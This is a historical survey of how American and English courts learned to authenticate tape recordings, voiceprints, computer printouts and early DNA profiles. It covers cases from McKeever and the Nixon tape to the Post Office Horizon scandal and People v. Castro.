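1. The device was capable of recording the conversation. Otherwise the tape may have come from somewhere else. An examiner can check, for instance, that the tape fits the machine that supposedly made it, since a cassette cannot have come from a reel-to-reel recorder.
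2. The operator was competent. A clumsy operator can lose or blur words without meaning to. A Pennsylvania court in 1951 rejected a recording with obvious breaks in it and blamed the operator's lack of skill, not deliberate editing.
3. The recording is authentic and correct. It may be a copy, or so incomplete that it misleads. In a California case of 1953, the court excluded a largely unintelligible recording because the jurors would have had to guess at what the speakers said.
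4. Nobody has changed, added to or deleted from it. This is the danger of editing, and it was the hardest to rule out. In a New York case the defence called a wiretap expert who had to admit that he could not tell whether anyone had inserted words, or even whether he had the original.
5. The proponent can show how the recording was kept. Someone might otherwise swap or alter it between the event and the trial. Roper advised giving the tape to a secretary, who could later testify that she had locked it away.
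6. Witnesses have identified the speakers. A jury might otherwise attribute incriminating words to the wrong person.
7. The speakers talked voluntarily and without inducement. This has nothing to do with the machine. The Georgia court drew on the law of confessions, which protects suspects from threats and pressure.

The seventh item, which barred inducement, did not suit most police recordings, because an undercover officer buying drugs is always inducing somebody to talk. Herlands did not want "a highly technical exposition" of the equipment, but he insisted on proof because nobody can cross-examine a recording.

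The jury never heard McKeever's tapes. He had made one of them with a Minifon recorder hidden under his coat, and the judge was satisfied that it was genuine. But only the last 16 of its 43 minutes were clear, and they were full of McKeever's own claims of innocence, so the judge let McKeever's lawyers read Jack Ball's recorded words aloud instead. In *United States v. McKeever* (1959), the Second Circuit, the federal appeal court for New York, reversed the convictions because the defence should have seen some grand jury testimony, but it approved the judge's treatment of the tape. Though genuine, the tape was inadmissible because playing it would have let McKeever testify without taking an oath or facing questions.

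### From a checklist to a general inquiry

The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeal court covering several midwestern states, adopted the seven requirements in *McMillan* in 1974. The Georgia Supreme Court adopted them the same year but later relaxed them somewhat, according to its opinion in *Saunders v. Padovani*. Two other appeal courts took a looser approach in 1977.

The Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Biggins* (1977) reduced what prosecutors had to show about a recording to four points: a competent operator, accurate equipment, no material alterations and identified speakers. Ulysses Biggins had sold heroin in an informant's bugged apartment. The police officer who recorded the sale from across the street never confirmed that the tape was accurate, and a stranger had copied and filtered it. The court admitted the tape anyway because it matched the accounts of the informant and a federal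 agent, who had both been in the room.

In *United States v. Fuentes* (1977), the Second Circuit accepted tapes even though the informant who wore the recorder had disappeared a month before trial, because agents had watched his meetings and sealed each tape in an envelope immediately afterwards. The court called the McKeever list valuable but refused to apply "inflexible criteria". It still required "clear and convincing evidence" that a tape was accurate, a much higher standard than Rule 901 sets for photographs. In 1998, the Tenth Circuit also rejected fixed criteria when a defendant objected that the government could not date a recording the FBI had found in his motor home.

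Courts agree on a flexible test, but disputes remain about how much it requires. The Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Bailey Belt* (2026) concerned a mother and son convicted of beating a man and running him over. A neighbour's home camera had recorded parts of the attack, but the footage had gaps, some longer than twenty minutes, and the neighbour had died before the trial. The defence suggested she had deleted clips to protect her niece. Two judges described the seven factors as "merely helpful guidelines" and upheld the use of the video because witnesses, voices, a burning car and the time stamps all supported it. They left the jury to weigh the gaps.

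Judge Kelly dissented. Nobody could say what make of camera it was, whether movement triggered it, or whether the phone app allowed deletions. She argued that the meaning of each factor must change with recording technology, and that somebody should at least explain how the device worked. Her objection shows a limit of the approach in *Biggins*, where the two witnesses had been present for the whole conversation. In the Belts' case, matching testimony could show that the surviving clips were genuine, but not why the others were missing.

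### England's version

English judges reached a general test more directly. In 1964 police investigating a murder in Bradford left two suspects alone in a room with a hidden microphone. The men talked in a Punjabi dialect, and the prosecution relied on the tape and translations of it. The Court of Criminal Appeal upheld their convictions in *Regina v Maqsud Ali* (1965), saying it could see "no difference in principle between a tape recording and a photograph". A tape was admissible if the prosecution could prove its accuracy, identify the voices and show its relevance. The judges advised caution and declined to set exhaustive rules.

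They left open how sure a judge had to be before admitting a tape. The question arose at the trial of two London detectives, Robson and Harris, whom *The Times* had accused of corruption based on its reporters' secret tapes. ICLR's *R v Robson*, in the main series of English law reports, dates the ruling to 21 March 1972. After experts disagreed about whether the tapes were originals, Mr Justice Shaw held that he needed only a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence of where each tape had come from and who had held it. Even if more was required, proof on the balance of probabilities was sufficient. A stricter test would have taken the final decision away from the jury.

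Other countries that started from the same English decision became stricter. The Supreme Court of India (1967) followed *Maqsud Ali* but required proof beyond reasonable doubt that nobody had tampered with a tape, because tape is easy to erase and reuse. In *S v Ramgobin and Others* (1986), a judge of South Africa's Natal Provincial Division applied a similar standard to the state's audio and video tapes in a political trial and excluded them.

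### The gap in the Nixon tape

The most famous examination of a tape was for a judge rather than a jury. On 20 June 1972, three days after the Watergate burglary, President Nixon talked to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, in an office with hidden microphones. When prosecutors obtained the recording late in 1973, 18½ minutes of it contained only a buzz. Nixon's secretary, Rose Mary Woods, testified that she might have accidentally erased about five minutes by pressing the record button and keeping her foot on the pedal while she answered the telephone.

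Judge John Sirica appointed six specialists in acoustics and recording, whom the White House and the special prosecutor had chosen jointly. Led by Richard Bolt, they listened to the tape, measured its electrical waveforms, and made test recordings on the Uher 5000 that Woods had used. They also spread a fluid containing fine magnetic particles over the tape to make the recorded patterns visible. When a recorder starts or stops, its erasing and recording heads leave small marks on the tape, which vary with the machine and the control the user pressed.

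The panel reported in May 1974 that the Uher had probably produced the whole buzz, in at least five separate operations. Each required someone to work the keys by hand, so a foot held on the pedal could not explain them. The erased section had probably contained speech, which no known method could recover. Some critics blamed a faulty electrical part in the recorder, but the panel rejected this explanation. It did not try to say who had erased the tape or why.

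Unlike most courts, the specialists had the original tape and the machine that had probably altered it. If someone had made the erasure first and then copied the result, as Keppel recommended, the copy would not have carried the marks. In the same month, *The Legal Aspects of Magnetic Tape Recordings* (1974), in the journal of the Audio Engineering Society, concluded that experts could detect some kinds of tampering but not others, and that detecting copies was a particular problem.

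The society took another two decades to write standards. In 1996 it published a recommended practice, AES27, on handling recordings sent for examination, and in 2000 a standard, AES43, on authenticating analogue tape. AES43 turned the panel's methods into a routine that included careful listening, magnetic development, waveform analysis and comparison with test recordings, and it was written for examiners who had the original tape. These documents do not bind judges, who can admit a tape without any laboratory examination. By 2000 police forces were already moving to digital recorders, whose files carry no magnetic marks to develop. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, an American body of forensic practitioners, has since covered those files in its *Best Practices for Digital Audio Authentication*.

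Acoustics Today (2015) reports that audio specialists now call the McKeever list the "Seven Tenets of Audio Authenticity". They adopted it as a professional standard while the courts that had devised it were treating it as optional.

### Voiceprints

Identifying a speaker from a recording normally required a witness who knew the voice. In 1962 Lawrence Kersta, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, proposed using a spectrograph instead, which turns speech into a chart of its frequencies over time. He argued in *Nature* that each person's charts were distinctive, and he called them voiceprints, by analogy with fingerprints.

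He had trained high-school girls for about a week and then asked them to sort charts of common words by speaker. Each set contained five, nine or twelve speakers, and the girls were right more than 99% of the time. This was much easier than police work because every chart had a match in the set, the speakers were not disguising their voices, and the examiners had several samples from each person. Young and Campbell reported much lower accuracy in 1967, with examiners right 78% of the time for words spoken in isolation and only 37% for words taken from different sentences.

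Oscar Tosi of Michigan State University ran a much larger study between 1968 and 1970, with federal money and help from the state police. He recorded 250 male students, and 29 examiners with about a month's training made nearly 35,000 comparisons. In the trials closest to casework, the recordings were made a month apart and the speaker might not be in the set. Examiners in those trials named the wrong man about 6% of the time and missed the right one about 13% of the time. Tosi argued that professionals could do better by refusing to answer when unsure. Leaving out the answers examiners had marked as uncertain cut the error rates to roughly 2% and 5%. The central scientific dispute became whether this adjustment was fair, because it assumed that working examiners would know when to refuse and that criminals on a telephone line would sound as consistent as students reading aloud.

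Courts, like the scientists, disagreed about voiceprints, both over the error rate and over who counted as the relevant scientists. A military appeal court accepted Kersta's testimony in 1967. A California court rejected it the following year, in the case of a man who had boasted of arson in a television interview filmed from behind. After Tosi published, Massachusetts's highest court and several federal appeal courts admitted voiceprints, but the federal appeal court in Washington excluded them in 1974 under Frye. California's Supreme Court did the same in *People v. Kelly* (1976). The only expert in that case was a police officer who had worked with Tosi, and the judges doubted that a man whose career depended on the technique could speak for a scientific field.

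The FBI asked the National Academy of Sciences to settle how reliable voiceprints were. Bolt chaired the committee, which included Tosi. Its 1979 report found that accuracy varied widely with the voices, the equipment, the recording conditions and the examiner, and that nobody had measured it across the range of real cases. The report urged great caution. It took no position for or against voiceprints in court, but said that any witness who used them should explain their limits.

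The FBI went on using voiceprint comparison to guide investigations but did not offer it in court. In 1986 it published a survey of 2,000 of its own comparisons. Examiners had reached a firm conclusion in only 696, with three known errors. The error count is hard to interpret because an error came to light only if something later in the investigation exposed it. Judges continued to disagree. Alaska's Supreme Court upheld voiceprint testimony in 1999, and a federal judge in Texas excluded it in 2003. In 2007 the international association of forensic phoneticians resolved that the approach had no scientific foundation.

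Speech experts still testify using other methods, which have caused similar disputes. In *Regina v Robb* (1991) the English Court of Appeal accepted a phonetician who had identified a voice by trained listening alone. But in 2002 the Northern Ireland Court of Appeal held that the jury needed acoustic measurements as well, in a case where an expert had testified that it was "highly probable" that a man convicted of burglary had made a call to ambulance control. According to Acoustics Today, the National Research Council has since criticised many fields, including audio forensics, for not testing their reliability and error rates.

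### The dates

American courts settled on a test for recordings about a century after the phonograph was invented and about thirty years after people could readily use tape recorders. England was quicker, partly because a single appeal court could state the rule for the whole country. The American date is approximate because federal courts had agreed on a flexible inquiry by the late 1970s, but not on how strong the proof should be.

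| Step | Date | Years from 1877 | Years from practical tape recorders, about 1948 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First admission, England | 1894 | 17 | Before tape |
| First approval by an American appeal court | 1906 | 29 | Before tape |
| Settled standard, England | 1965, refined in 1972 | 88 | 17 |
| Codified standard, United States (Rule 901, in general terms) | 1975 | 98 | 27 |
| Settled standard, United States | About 1977 | 100 | 29 |
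| Engineering standard for authenticating tape | 2000 | 123 | 52 |

Voiceprints appeared in 1962 and reached a court within five years, but American courts never agreed on whether to admit them. Cloned voices have since reopened the question of whether recognizing a voice is enough to identify the speaker.

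## Computer records, from the 1960s to the Post Office Horizon scandal

Businesses moved their accounts from ledgers to computers during the 1950s and 1960s and soon began using printouts as evidence in court to collect debts. Courts had long accepted merchants' account books despite the hearsay rule, reasoning that a firm that relies on its books has good reason to keep them accurate. By the 1930s, American statutes had widened this practice into a business-records exception that covered the routine records of any business and no longer required the clerk who made an entry to testify.

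A printout did not fit the business records exception easily. Suppose a customer disputes a bill from a hardware firm. A salesman filled out a slip, a typist punched the figures into a card, a program added them to the customer's balance, and a magnetic tape stored the total. A year later, when the firm sues, somebody prints the total on a sheet of paper. The sheet is not the original book of account, and nobody can read the tape by eye. The salesman and the typist never saw the sheet, so it is not their statement. The total also depends on a program, which may have added wrongly. Finally, the exception covered records made at the time in the ordinary course of business, but the firm printed the sheet for a lawsuit. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court had refused to stretch the exception to a railway's report on an accident that was likely to end in court.

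### The American answer

Nebraska's supreme court dealt with most of these objections in *Transport Indemnity v. Seib* (1965). An insurer had sued a customer for unpaid premiums and relied on a printout of his account. Its director of accounting explained how staff entered information into the machine daily. The court applied the state's ordinary business-records statute, which did not require records to take a particular form. It treated the tape as the record and the printout as a way of reading it, so it did not matter that the company had printed the sheet for trial.

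Mississippi had no such statute, and its supreme court extended the old common-law rule on account books instead. In *King v. Murdock Acceptance Corporation* (1969), it allowed a finance company to prove its accounts by printout on three conditions:

1. the computer was of a kind recognized as standard equipment;
2. the business made the entries in its regular course, at or near the time of the events;
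3. testimony satisfied the judge that the sources of the information, and the method and time of preparation, made the record trustworthy.

These conditions rely more on the habits of the business than on the machine, since standard equipment can run a faulty program. The assumption was that a firm billing thousands of customers from the same tape would hear about its mistakes. The court did not think printouts were infallible, and opponents could challenge them like any other business records.

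The Federal Rules of Evidence adopted this approach in 1975. Rule 803(6), the business-records exception, covered a "data compilation, in any form", which the drafters meant to include computer storage. Another rule treated an accurate printout as an original. Rule 901(b)(9) let a party authenticate the output by showing that the process produced an accurate result. An opponent could still have a business record excluded by showing that its source or the way it was prepared was untrustworthy, and a 2014 amendment confirmed that the opponent carries this burden.

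A few judges have wanted much stronger proof that computer evidence is reliable than most courts require. When the Second Circuit accepted experts' computer simulation of a car braking device in *Perma Research v. Singer* (1976), Judge Van Graafeiland dissented. He wrote that he had received too many computerized demands for bills he had already paid to treat a computer's product as "the equivalent of Holy Writ". In 2005 a bankruptcy appeal panel upheld a judge who had rejected American Express's records of a cardholder's debts, even though the cardholder had not appeared to contest them. The company's witness could not explain the hardware, the software or the controls against altered entries.

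The business-records exception also assumes that a person with knowledge supplied the information. That is true of a ledger entry typed into a computer, but not of a call log that a telephone exchange generates automatically. Many American courts now hold that machine-generated records are not hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit applied this rule to a pin that Google Earth had automatically placed at the coordinates of an arrest near the Mexican border. When the hearsay rule does not apply, authentication is often the only remaining check, which makes Rule 901(b)(9) more important.

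### How courts use Rule 901(b)(9)

The legal scholar Edward Imwinkelried wants to repeal that provision because it concerns a system that produces items, while every other example in Rule 901(b) concerns a particular item, such as a letter or a recorded voice. He thinks the validity of a system belongs under the stricter test for expert methods. Capra, the rules committee's drafter, agreed that the provision was an awkward fit but worried that repeal would cause problems for simple devices such as electric scales. The committee left the provision unchanged in November 2025.

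*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, tested that worry. It searched two legal databases for federal opinions citing the provision between 1 January 2020 and 1 April 2026 and found only nineteen, twelve civil and seven criminal. Sixteen came from trial courts. Of the nineteen opinions, twelve held the evidence admissible or potentially admissible, and seven excluded it.

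Six of the nineteen cases involved documents that people had compiled from electronic data, such as a spreadsheet of encrypted messages. Another six involved data or messages taken directly from a device. Four involved images of what a device displayed, and none involved a set of scales. Only one case involved AI, which had allegedly decrypted and organized the messages in the spreadsheet.

Proponents used the provision to authenticate their evidence in only two cases. Opponents raised it in eight, often to complain that the proponent should have used it. Thirteen opinions mentioned the usual alternative, testimony from a witness that the item is what the proponent claims. Courts found the evidence admissible, or potentially admissible, in ten of the seventeen cases where the proponent did not rely on the provision.

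The essay acknowledges that its sample is small and leaves out cases in which nobody objected or the judge ruled without a written opinion. Scales may be missing because nobody argues about them. Still, the opinions show that courts usually admit computer evidence without requiring proof that the system is accurate. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), the Eighth Circuit accepted testimony from a witness who had followed missing mail with an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, although she did not know how it worked inside.

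Some judges who did apply the provision demanded more than authentication normally requires. A New York judge refused blanket approval of the encrypted-message spreadsheets because the government's certificate did not establish the data's origins or reliability. A Mississippi court found the certificates for a delivery truck's tracking data inadequate because they did not address the system's accuracy. The essay argues that reliability does not belong in a rule with such a low standard of proof, but it recommends keeping the provision for now. The pending federal proposal on AI evidence, Rule 707, no longer covers ordinary computer data, so Rule 901(b)(9) may be the only check on the accuracy of such data when a lay witness presents it.

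### England tries a stricter rule

In *Myers v DPP* (1964), the defendant had bought wrecked cars, stolen others of the same type, and sold the stolen cars under the wrecks' identities. Prosecutors proved this with the manufacturer's microfilmed records, in which production-line workers had written down the numbers cast into engine blocks. The House of Lords held by three to two that the records were inadmissible hearsay, because nobody could identify the workers, and that only Parliament could create a new exception. It upheld the conviction on the other evidence.

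The Criminal Evidence Act 1965 admitted trade and business records if the person who supplied the information had personal knowledge of it. Records compiled by production-line workers could meet this condition, but records generated automatically by a machine could not. In *R v Pettigrew* (1980), prosecutors wanted to trace stolen banknotes with a Bank of England printout of serial numbers. The Court of Appeal held the printout inadmissible because a machine had read the numbers and no person had known them.

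Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, in force from 1986, set a special test for computer evidence. As Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, summarized it in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the party relying on the evidence had to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been operating properly at all material times, and that any faults had not affected the output. Parliament had passed a similar rule for civil cases in 1968.

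The courts soon made section 69 easy to satisfy. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a woman was prosecuted for theft after a store detective checked the till rolls and found no record of the goods. The House of Lords held that the detective, who was familiar with the tills, could vouch for the computer behind them, and thought prosecutors would rarely need an expert. A signed certificate from someone responsible for the computer's operation would normally be enough too.

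In 1997 the Law Commission, the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69. It argued that the section missed the main source of error, because most errors were either immediately obvious or came from wrong data that someone had typed in, which a properly working computer would reproduce. It also thought that networks were making the test harder to meet, since a party might have a printout from someone else's system and no way to prove that the system had worked. Finally, it saw little logic in applying the test to a printout offered as evidence but not to one on which an expert had based an opinion.

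The Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999 repealed section 69 from April 2000. Under the common law, courts presume that mechanical instruments were working properly at the relevant time unless there is evidence to the contrary. Judges had applied this presumption to speedometers and traffic lights, and the Commission expected it to cover computers. Once the defence raises real evidence of a fault, the prosecution must prove that the system worked.

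The comparison with traffic lights has a weakness. A broken light usually misleads everyone at the junction, and somebody reports it, but a software fault can affect one user on one evening and leave an entry that looks like any other.

### Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999, as Parliament was repealing section 69. Most branches were small businesses run by self-employed subpostmasters, whose contracts made them responsible for losses. Horizon used the transactions it had recorded to calculate how much cash and stock each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster pay the difference.

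Several faults made Horizon report shortfalls that did not exist. One bug, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, could stop one counter from showing what another had recorded, so staff could enter the same transfer twice. At Dalmellington in 2015, a screen froze as a subpostmistress entered a delivery of £8,000 in cash. She pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded £32,000, so her branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu staff could also remotely insert or change entries in a branch's accounts, which the Post Office denied for years.

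A subpostmaster could see a wrong total but not what had caused it. Fujitsu held the detailed transaction records and its own log of known errors, and the Post Office, which investigated and prosecuted most of the cases, decided which of these records to request and which to hand over to the defence. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her computer expert asked for data that might reveal a fault and received only part of it, and the judge refused to halt the trial. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution. Shortly before the trial he had written up a bug that made discrepancies disappear from branch screens, and nobody told the defence. Misra was convicted and sent to prison while pregnant.

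Many others never had a trial. A subpostmaster who could not explain a shortfall had to declare the accounts correct to open the next day, and a false declaration was itself a crime. Jo Hamilton, accused of taking £36,000 from her branch in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop the theft charge if she repaid the money and did not blame Horizon.

Counts of Horizon prosecutions depend on which prosecutors they include. *UK Government Seeks Expert Views On Computer Evidence* (Biles, 2025) attributes more than 700 prosecutions to Horizon's failures, roughly the number the Post Office brought itself. Including cases brought by the Crown Prosecution Service and other bodies, there were more than 900 prosecutions between 1999 and 2015.

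Alan Bates and 554 other claimants, most of them subpostmasters, brought a civil case against the Post Office. Their lawyers obtained evidence that criminal defendants had not been able to get, including Fujitsu's error logs. In *Bates v Post Office* (December 2019), Mr Justice Fraser examined 29 alleged bugs and found that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust and that the later version also contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls.

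In *Hamilton v Post Office* (April 2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions under appeal. The judges found that the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose Horizon's faults. They also found that it had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating shortfalls shown in Horizon as real losses that the accused had to explain.

Appeals were slow and many victims did not appeal, so Parliament took the unusual step of quashing convictions by statute. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 24 May 2024, and Scotland passed its own Act. The Westminster Act does not cover everyone. According to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over benefit fraud,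 and its review of those cases was still under way in late July 2026.

### Would section 69 have helped?

Critics of the 1999 repeal blame the presumption for these convictions. A defendant needed evidence of a fault to displace it, and the accuser held that evidence. The barrister Stephen Mason was campaigning against the presumption before the scandal was widely known. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), written at the Ministry of Justice's request, adds that judges often refuse to order disclosure when computer evidence is in dispute, and that the defence needs more resources to challenge claims that a system is reliable. Horizon's errors also count against the Law Commission's premise, since they were neither obvious at once nor caused by subpostmasters typing in the wrong figures.

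Others think the presumption mattered less than the Post Office's conduct. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a post on the blog Post Office Scandal, which has followed the affair closely, reports no known subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. It was not needed against defendants who had pleaded guilty. If section 69 had survived, a Fujitsu engineer could probably have signed a certificate that Horizon was working, much as one testified against Misra.

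Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks and also produced false shortfalls. The Post Office brought Capture prosecutions in the 1990s, even though section 69 still required proof that a computer had worked. In the March 2026 debate in Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has campaigned for the victims, put the number of Capture convictions at fewer than 30 and said that the Post Office was opposing the first of them to reach the Court of Appeal.

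This suggests that a rule of proof does little good if a short assurance satisfies it. The subpostmasters needed access to the error logs, which they could have had under either legal regime if judges had insisted on disclosure. The presumption probably made judges less likely to insist, because a defendant had to give some reason for suspecting the computer, and the best reasons were in the logs.

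### The search for a replacement

Successive British governments defended the presumption on practical grounds. In a February 2026 speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026), the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron quoted a Conservative minister from April 2024 and a Labour minister from December 2024. Both had argued that so many cases rely on computer evidence that changing the presumption would cause delays. Kidron asked how such widespread evidence could be left "above the law".

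The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence from 21 January to 15 April 2025. The justice minister Baroness Levitt described the outcome eleven months later in a speech recorded in Parallel Parliament's *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026* (2026). Respondents disagreed about whether there was a problem. Some blamed the Horizon convictions on withheld evidence, and even experts who wanted reform could not agree on how to define computer evidence.

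Levitt estimated that prosecutors rely on computer evidence in 90% of criminal cases. This evidence, such as CCTV footage or emergency department notes, is usually uncontroversial. Without the presumption, prosecutors might have to prove that every device was reliable, and defence lawyers would insist on it. She gave the example of a rape case that depends on messages sent through a social media company. Most such companies are based abroad, and British police cannot compel them to certify that their systems were working.

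Levitt was answering an amendment from Chakrabarti, who had first proposed reviving section 69 and then offered a milder version. The milder version would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. This would seem to spare prosecutors most of the routine proof that Levitt feared. She objected that it would still cover body-worn video and single phone messages, and that mistakes in a statute are hard to correct. Earlier in the debate, as Parallel Parliament records, Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had long campaigned for the subpostmasters, had pointed out that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and their criminal courts still function. He was relying on a letter from Levitt, who answered that the foreign comparisons needed more work.

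Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment after Levitt promised to ask the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules of the criminal courts, for enhanced disclosure and other safeguards where computer-generated evidence could decide an issue. On 1 May, the committee approved draft rules, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, *1 May 2026 minutes*, 2026).

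The draft looks narrower than what was promised. Its stated aim is to encourage compliance with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 117 is the modern business-records exception. Section 129 requires proof that information a person entered into a machine was accurate, but expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set. Better compliance would help where someone had typed in a wrong figure but would do little about a software bug.

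The committee signed the Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026 in June, and most of them took effect on 5 October. They did not change the part on hearsay, so the presumption of reliability remained after both the scandal and the call for evidence. Even a new rule would probably leave it in place, because disclosure rules govern what the parties must hand over, whereas the presumption is part of the common law.

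### The dates

Few businesses had computers before about 1960, so the table counts from then as well as from ENIAC's public display in 1946.

| Step | Date | Years from 1946 | Years from about 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First admission, United States (earliest leading appeal decision) | 1965 | 19 | 5 |
| Codified standard, English civil cases | 1968 | 22 | 8 |
| Codified standard, United States, by then largely settled | 1975 | 29 | 15 |
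| Codified standard, English criminal cases (section 69) | 1984 | 38 | 24 |
| Repeal of section 69, leaving the presumption | 1999 | 53 | 39 |
| Reopening, England (the *Bates* judgment) | 2019 | 73 | 59 |

American courts took only about five years to accept printouts after they came into common business use, largely because the courts could extend an existing rule. In England, the government did not seriously challenge the presumption that computers work correctly for two decades. Another seven years passed between the *Bates* judgment and a draft rule in 2026, which keeps the presumption.

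## DNA profiling, from 1984 to software that interprets mixtures

Courts could treat a computer printout as a kind of ledger, but DNA profiling was a new science, so judges applied the tests for expert methods, usually Frye's test of general acceptance. In September 1984 Alec Jeffreys, a geneticist at the University of Leicester, looked at an X-ray film of DNA from several people, including a technician and her parents. Each person's DNA had left a different pattern of dark bands, and all the technician's bands came from one parent or the other. Jeffreys published the finding in 1985 and called the pattern a DNA fingerprint.

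### Bands on a film

DNA is a long molecule built from four chemical units, and nearly all of the sequence of these units is the same in everyone. But at some places a stretch of the sequence repeats many times in a row, and the number of repeats varies widely from person to person. Geneticists call such a place a locus and each of its versions an allele. A person has two alleles at each locus, one from each parent.

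*Evaluating the Admissibility of New Genetic Identification Tests* (Thompson, 1993) describes the method that laboratories first used. Analysts extracted DNA from a stain and added an enzyme that cuts the molecule wherever a particular sequence occurs. Fragments with more repeats were longer. An electric current then drew the fragments through a gel, where shorter ones travel faster, which sorted them by length. The analysts fixed them to a nylon membrane and added a radioactive probe that binds to only one locus. When they laid X-ray film on the membrane, the probe left dark bands on the film, usually one for each of a person's two alleles, so three or four probes usually gave six or eight bands.

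The analyst must then decide whether the stain and the suspect match. If their bands are clearly in different positions, the suspect did not leave the stain, and the court needs no statistics. If the bands line up within the error of measurement, the court also needs to know how rare the pattern is, because a match proves little if one person in ten would also match. Courts had trouble first with the laboratory work used to declare a match, and then with the population genetics used to estimate how rare the pattern was.

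### Pitchfork, Andrews and a run of admissions

The first criminal investigation to use DNA profiling cleared a suspect. Someone had raped and murdered two fifteen-year-old girls in neighbouring Leicestershire villages, Lynda Mann in 1983 and Dawn Ashworth in 1986. Richard Buckland, seventeen, confessed to the second murder but denied the first. Jeffreys found that the same man had attacked both girls and that he was not Buckland. In 1987 the police asked about 5,000 local men for samples, and none matched. Then a bakery worker said in a pub that he had given blood in the name of a colleague, Colin Pitchfork. Pitchfork's DNA matched, and he received a life sentence in January 1988. He had pleaded guilty, so no court had to rule on the DNA evidence.

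In the United States, two commercial laboratories, Lifecodes and Cellmark, began selling DNA tests in 1987, and the FBI began its own testing in 1988. Thompson reports that some observers called this a "race to the courthouse", because early acceptance would help each company license its version to police laboratories. In November 1987 a Florida jury convicted Tommie Lee Andrews of rape after Lifecodes matched his blood to semen from the victim. An expert testified that the chance of another person matching was 1 in 839,914,540. The state's appeal court upheld the conviction in 1988. *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence* (Kaye, 2025) identifies the decision as the first reported appellate opinion on DNA profiling. The judges mainly considered whether the evidence would help the jury, but thought it would also pass the Frye test.

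Few defendants could find an expert to contradict the laboratories, and some judges were enthusiastic. In 1988, in *People v. Wesley*, a New York county court in Albany called DNA profiling the greatest advance in the search for truth since cross-examination. The judge believed that a badly performed test would leave the film blank, so a laboratory might get no answer but would not get a wrong one. By early 1989 at least nine states had admitted DNA evidence, and no reported ruling had found that it failed Frye.

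### *People v. Castro*

On 5 February 1987, Vilma Ponce, who was 20 and seven months pregnant, and her two-year-old daughter were stabbed to death in their Bronx apartment. Detectives noticed what looked like blood on the wristwatch of Joseph Castro, who said it was his. The testing company Lifecodes compared DNA from the watch with Castro's and Ponce's and declared that the blood was Ponce's. According to King's *DNA Forensic Testing Industry Faces Challenge To Credibility*, the company put the odds against a chance match at 100 million to one.

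Castro's lawyers, Peter Neufeld and Barry Scheck, went to a scientific meeting on Long Island in late 1988. Banbury Center's *DNA Technology and Forensic Science* (2017) describes how they discussed the evidence there with Richard Roberts, a molecular biologist and prosecution expert, and Eric Lander, a mathematician and geneticist who testified for the defence. The pretrial hearing that followed lasted twelve weeks and produced about 5,000 pages of transcript.

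The defence went through the films one by one. The worst problem was at a locus called DXYS14, where Lifecodes had discounted two unexplained bands as contamination. The company did not apply the probe again to see whether the bands came back, test for bacterial DNA, or expose the film for longer than one night, and these checks were no longer possible by the time of the hearing.

At another locus Ponce's DNA showed a single band, which could mean that she had inherited the same allele from both parents or that a longer fragment had decayed. A probe for a long fragment that everyone has would have shown whether her DNA had decayed, but Lifecodes did not use one. Lifecodes also tried to determine the sex of the person whose blood was on the watch without running both a male and a female sample for comparison. In a test for bacterial DNA, a sample of pure human DNA gave a signal, so something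 in the test was contaminated.

Lifecodes declared matches by eye but used a different rule to count how many people in its database had the same bands. Suppose a laboratory accepts two bands as the same when they are within six millimetres of each other, but counts database entries only when they are within two. The count will leave out people whose bands the laboratory would have called a match, so the pattern will look rarer than it is. Roberts, a prosecution witness, and two defence experts testified that the two rules must be the same.

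Experts from both sides then took the unusual step of meeting without the lawyers, and wrote a joint statement that the results could not support the match Lifecodes had declared. Roberts and a second prosecution witness, Carl Dobkin, testified again, this time for the defence. They still thought that DNA testing was reliable in general, but said the DXYS14 result was inconclusive because the laboratory had not done enough tests.

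In its ruling, the New York Supreme Court (1989), which despite its name is a trial court, asked three questions:

1. Do scientists generally accept the theory that DNA can identify people?
2. Do they generally accept the existing techniques as able to give reliable results?
3. Did this laboratory carry out those techniques properly in this case?

Frye covered only the first two questions, and the judge answered yes to both. He added the third because he thought the tests were too complex, and their effect on a jury too strong, for general acceptance to be enough. Lifecodes failed the third question on its claimed match but passed on the exclusion, since every expert agreed that the blood on the watch was not Castro's. The jury could therefore have heard evidence that Castro's account of the blood was false, but not that it was Ponce's.

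Castro pleaded guilty later in 1989, before the case reached a jury, and admitted that the blood came from Ponce. So Lifecodes's conclusion was correct, although its work could not prove it.

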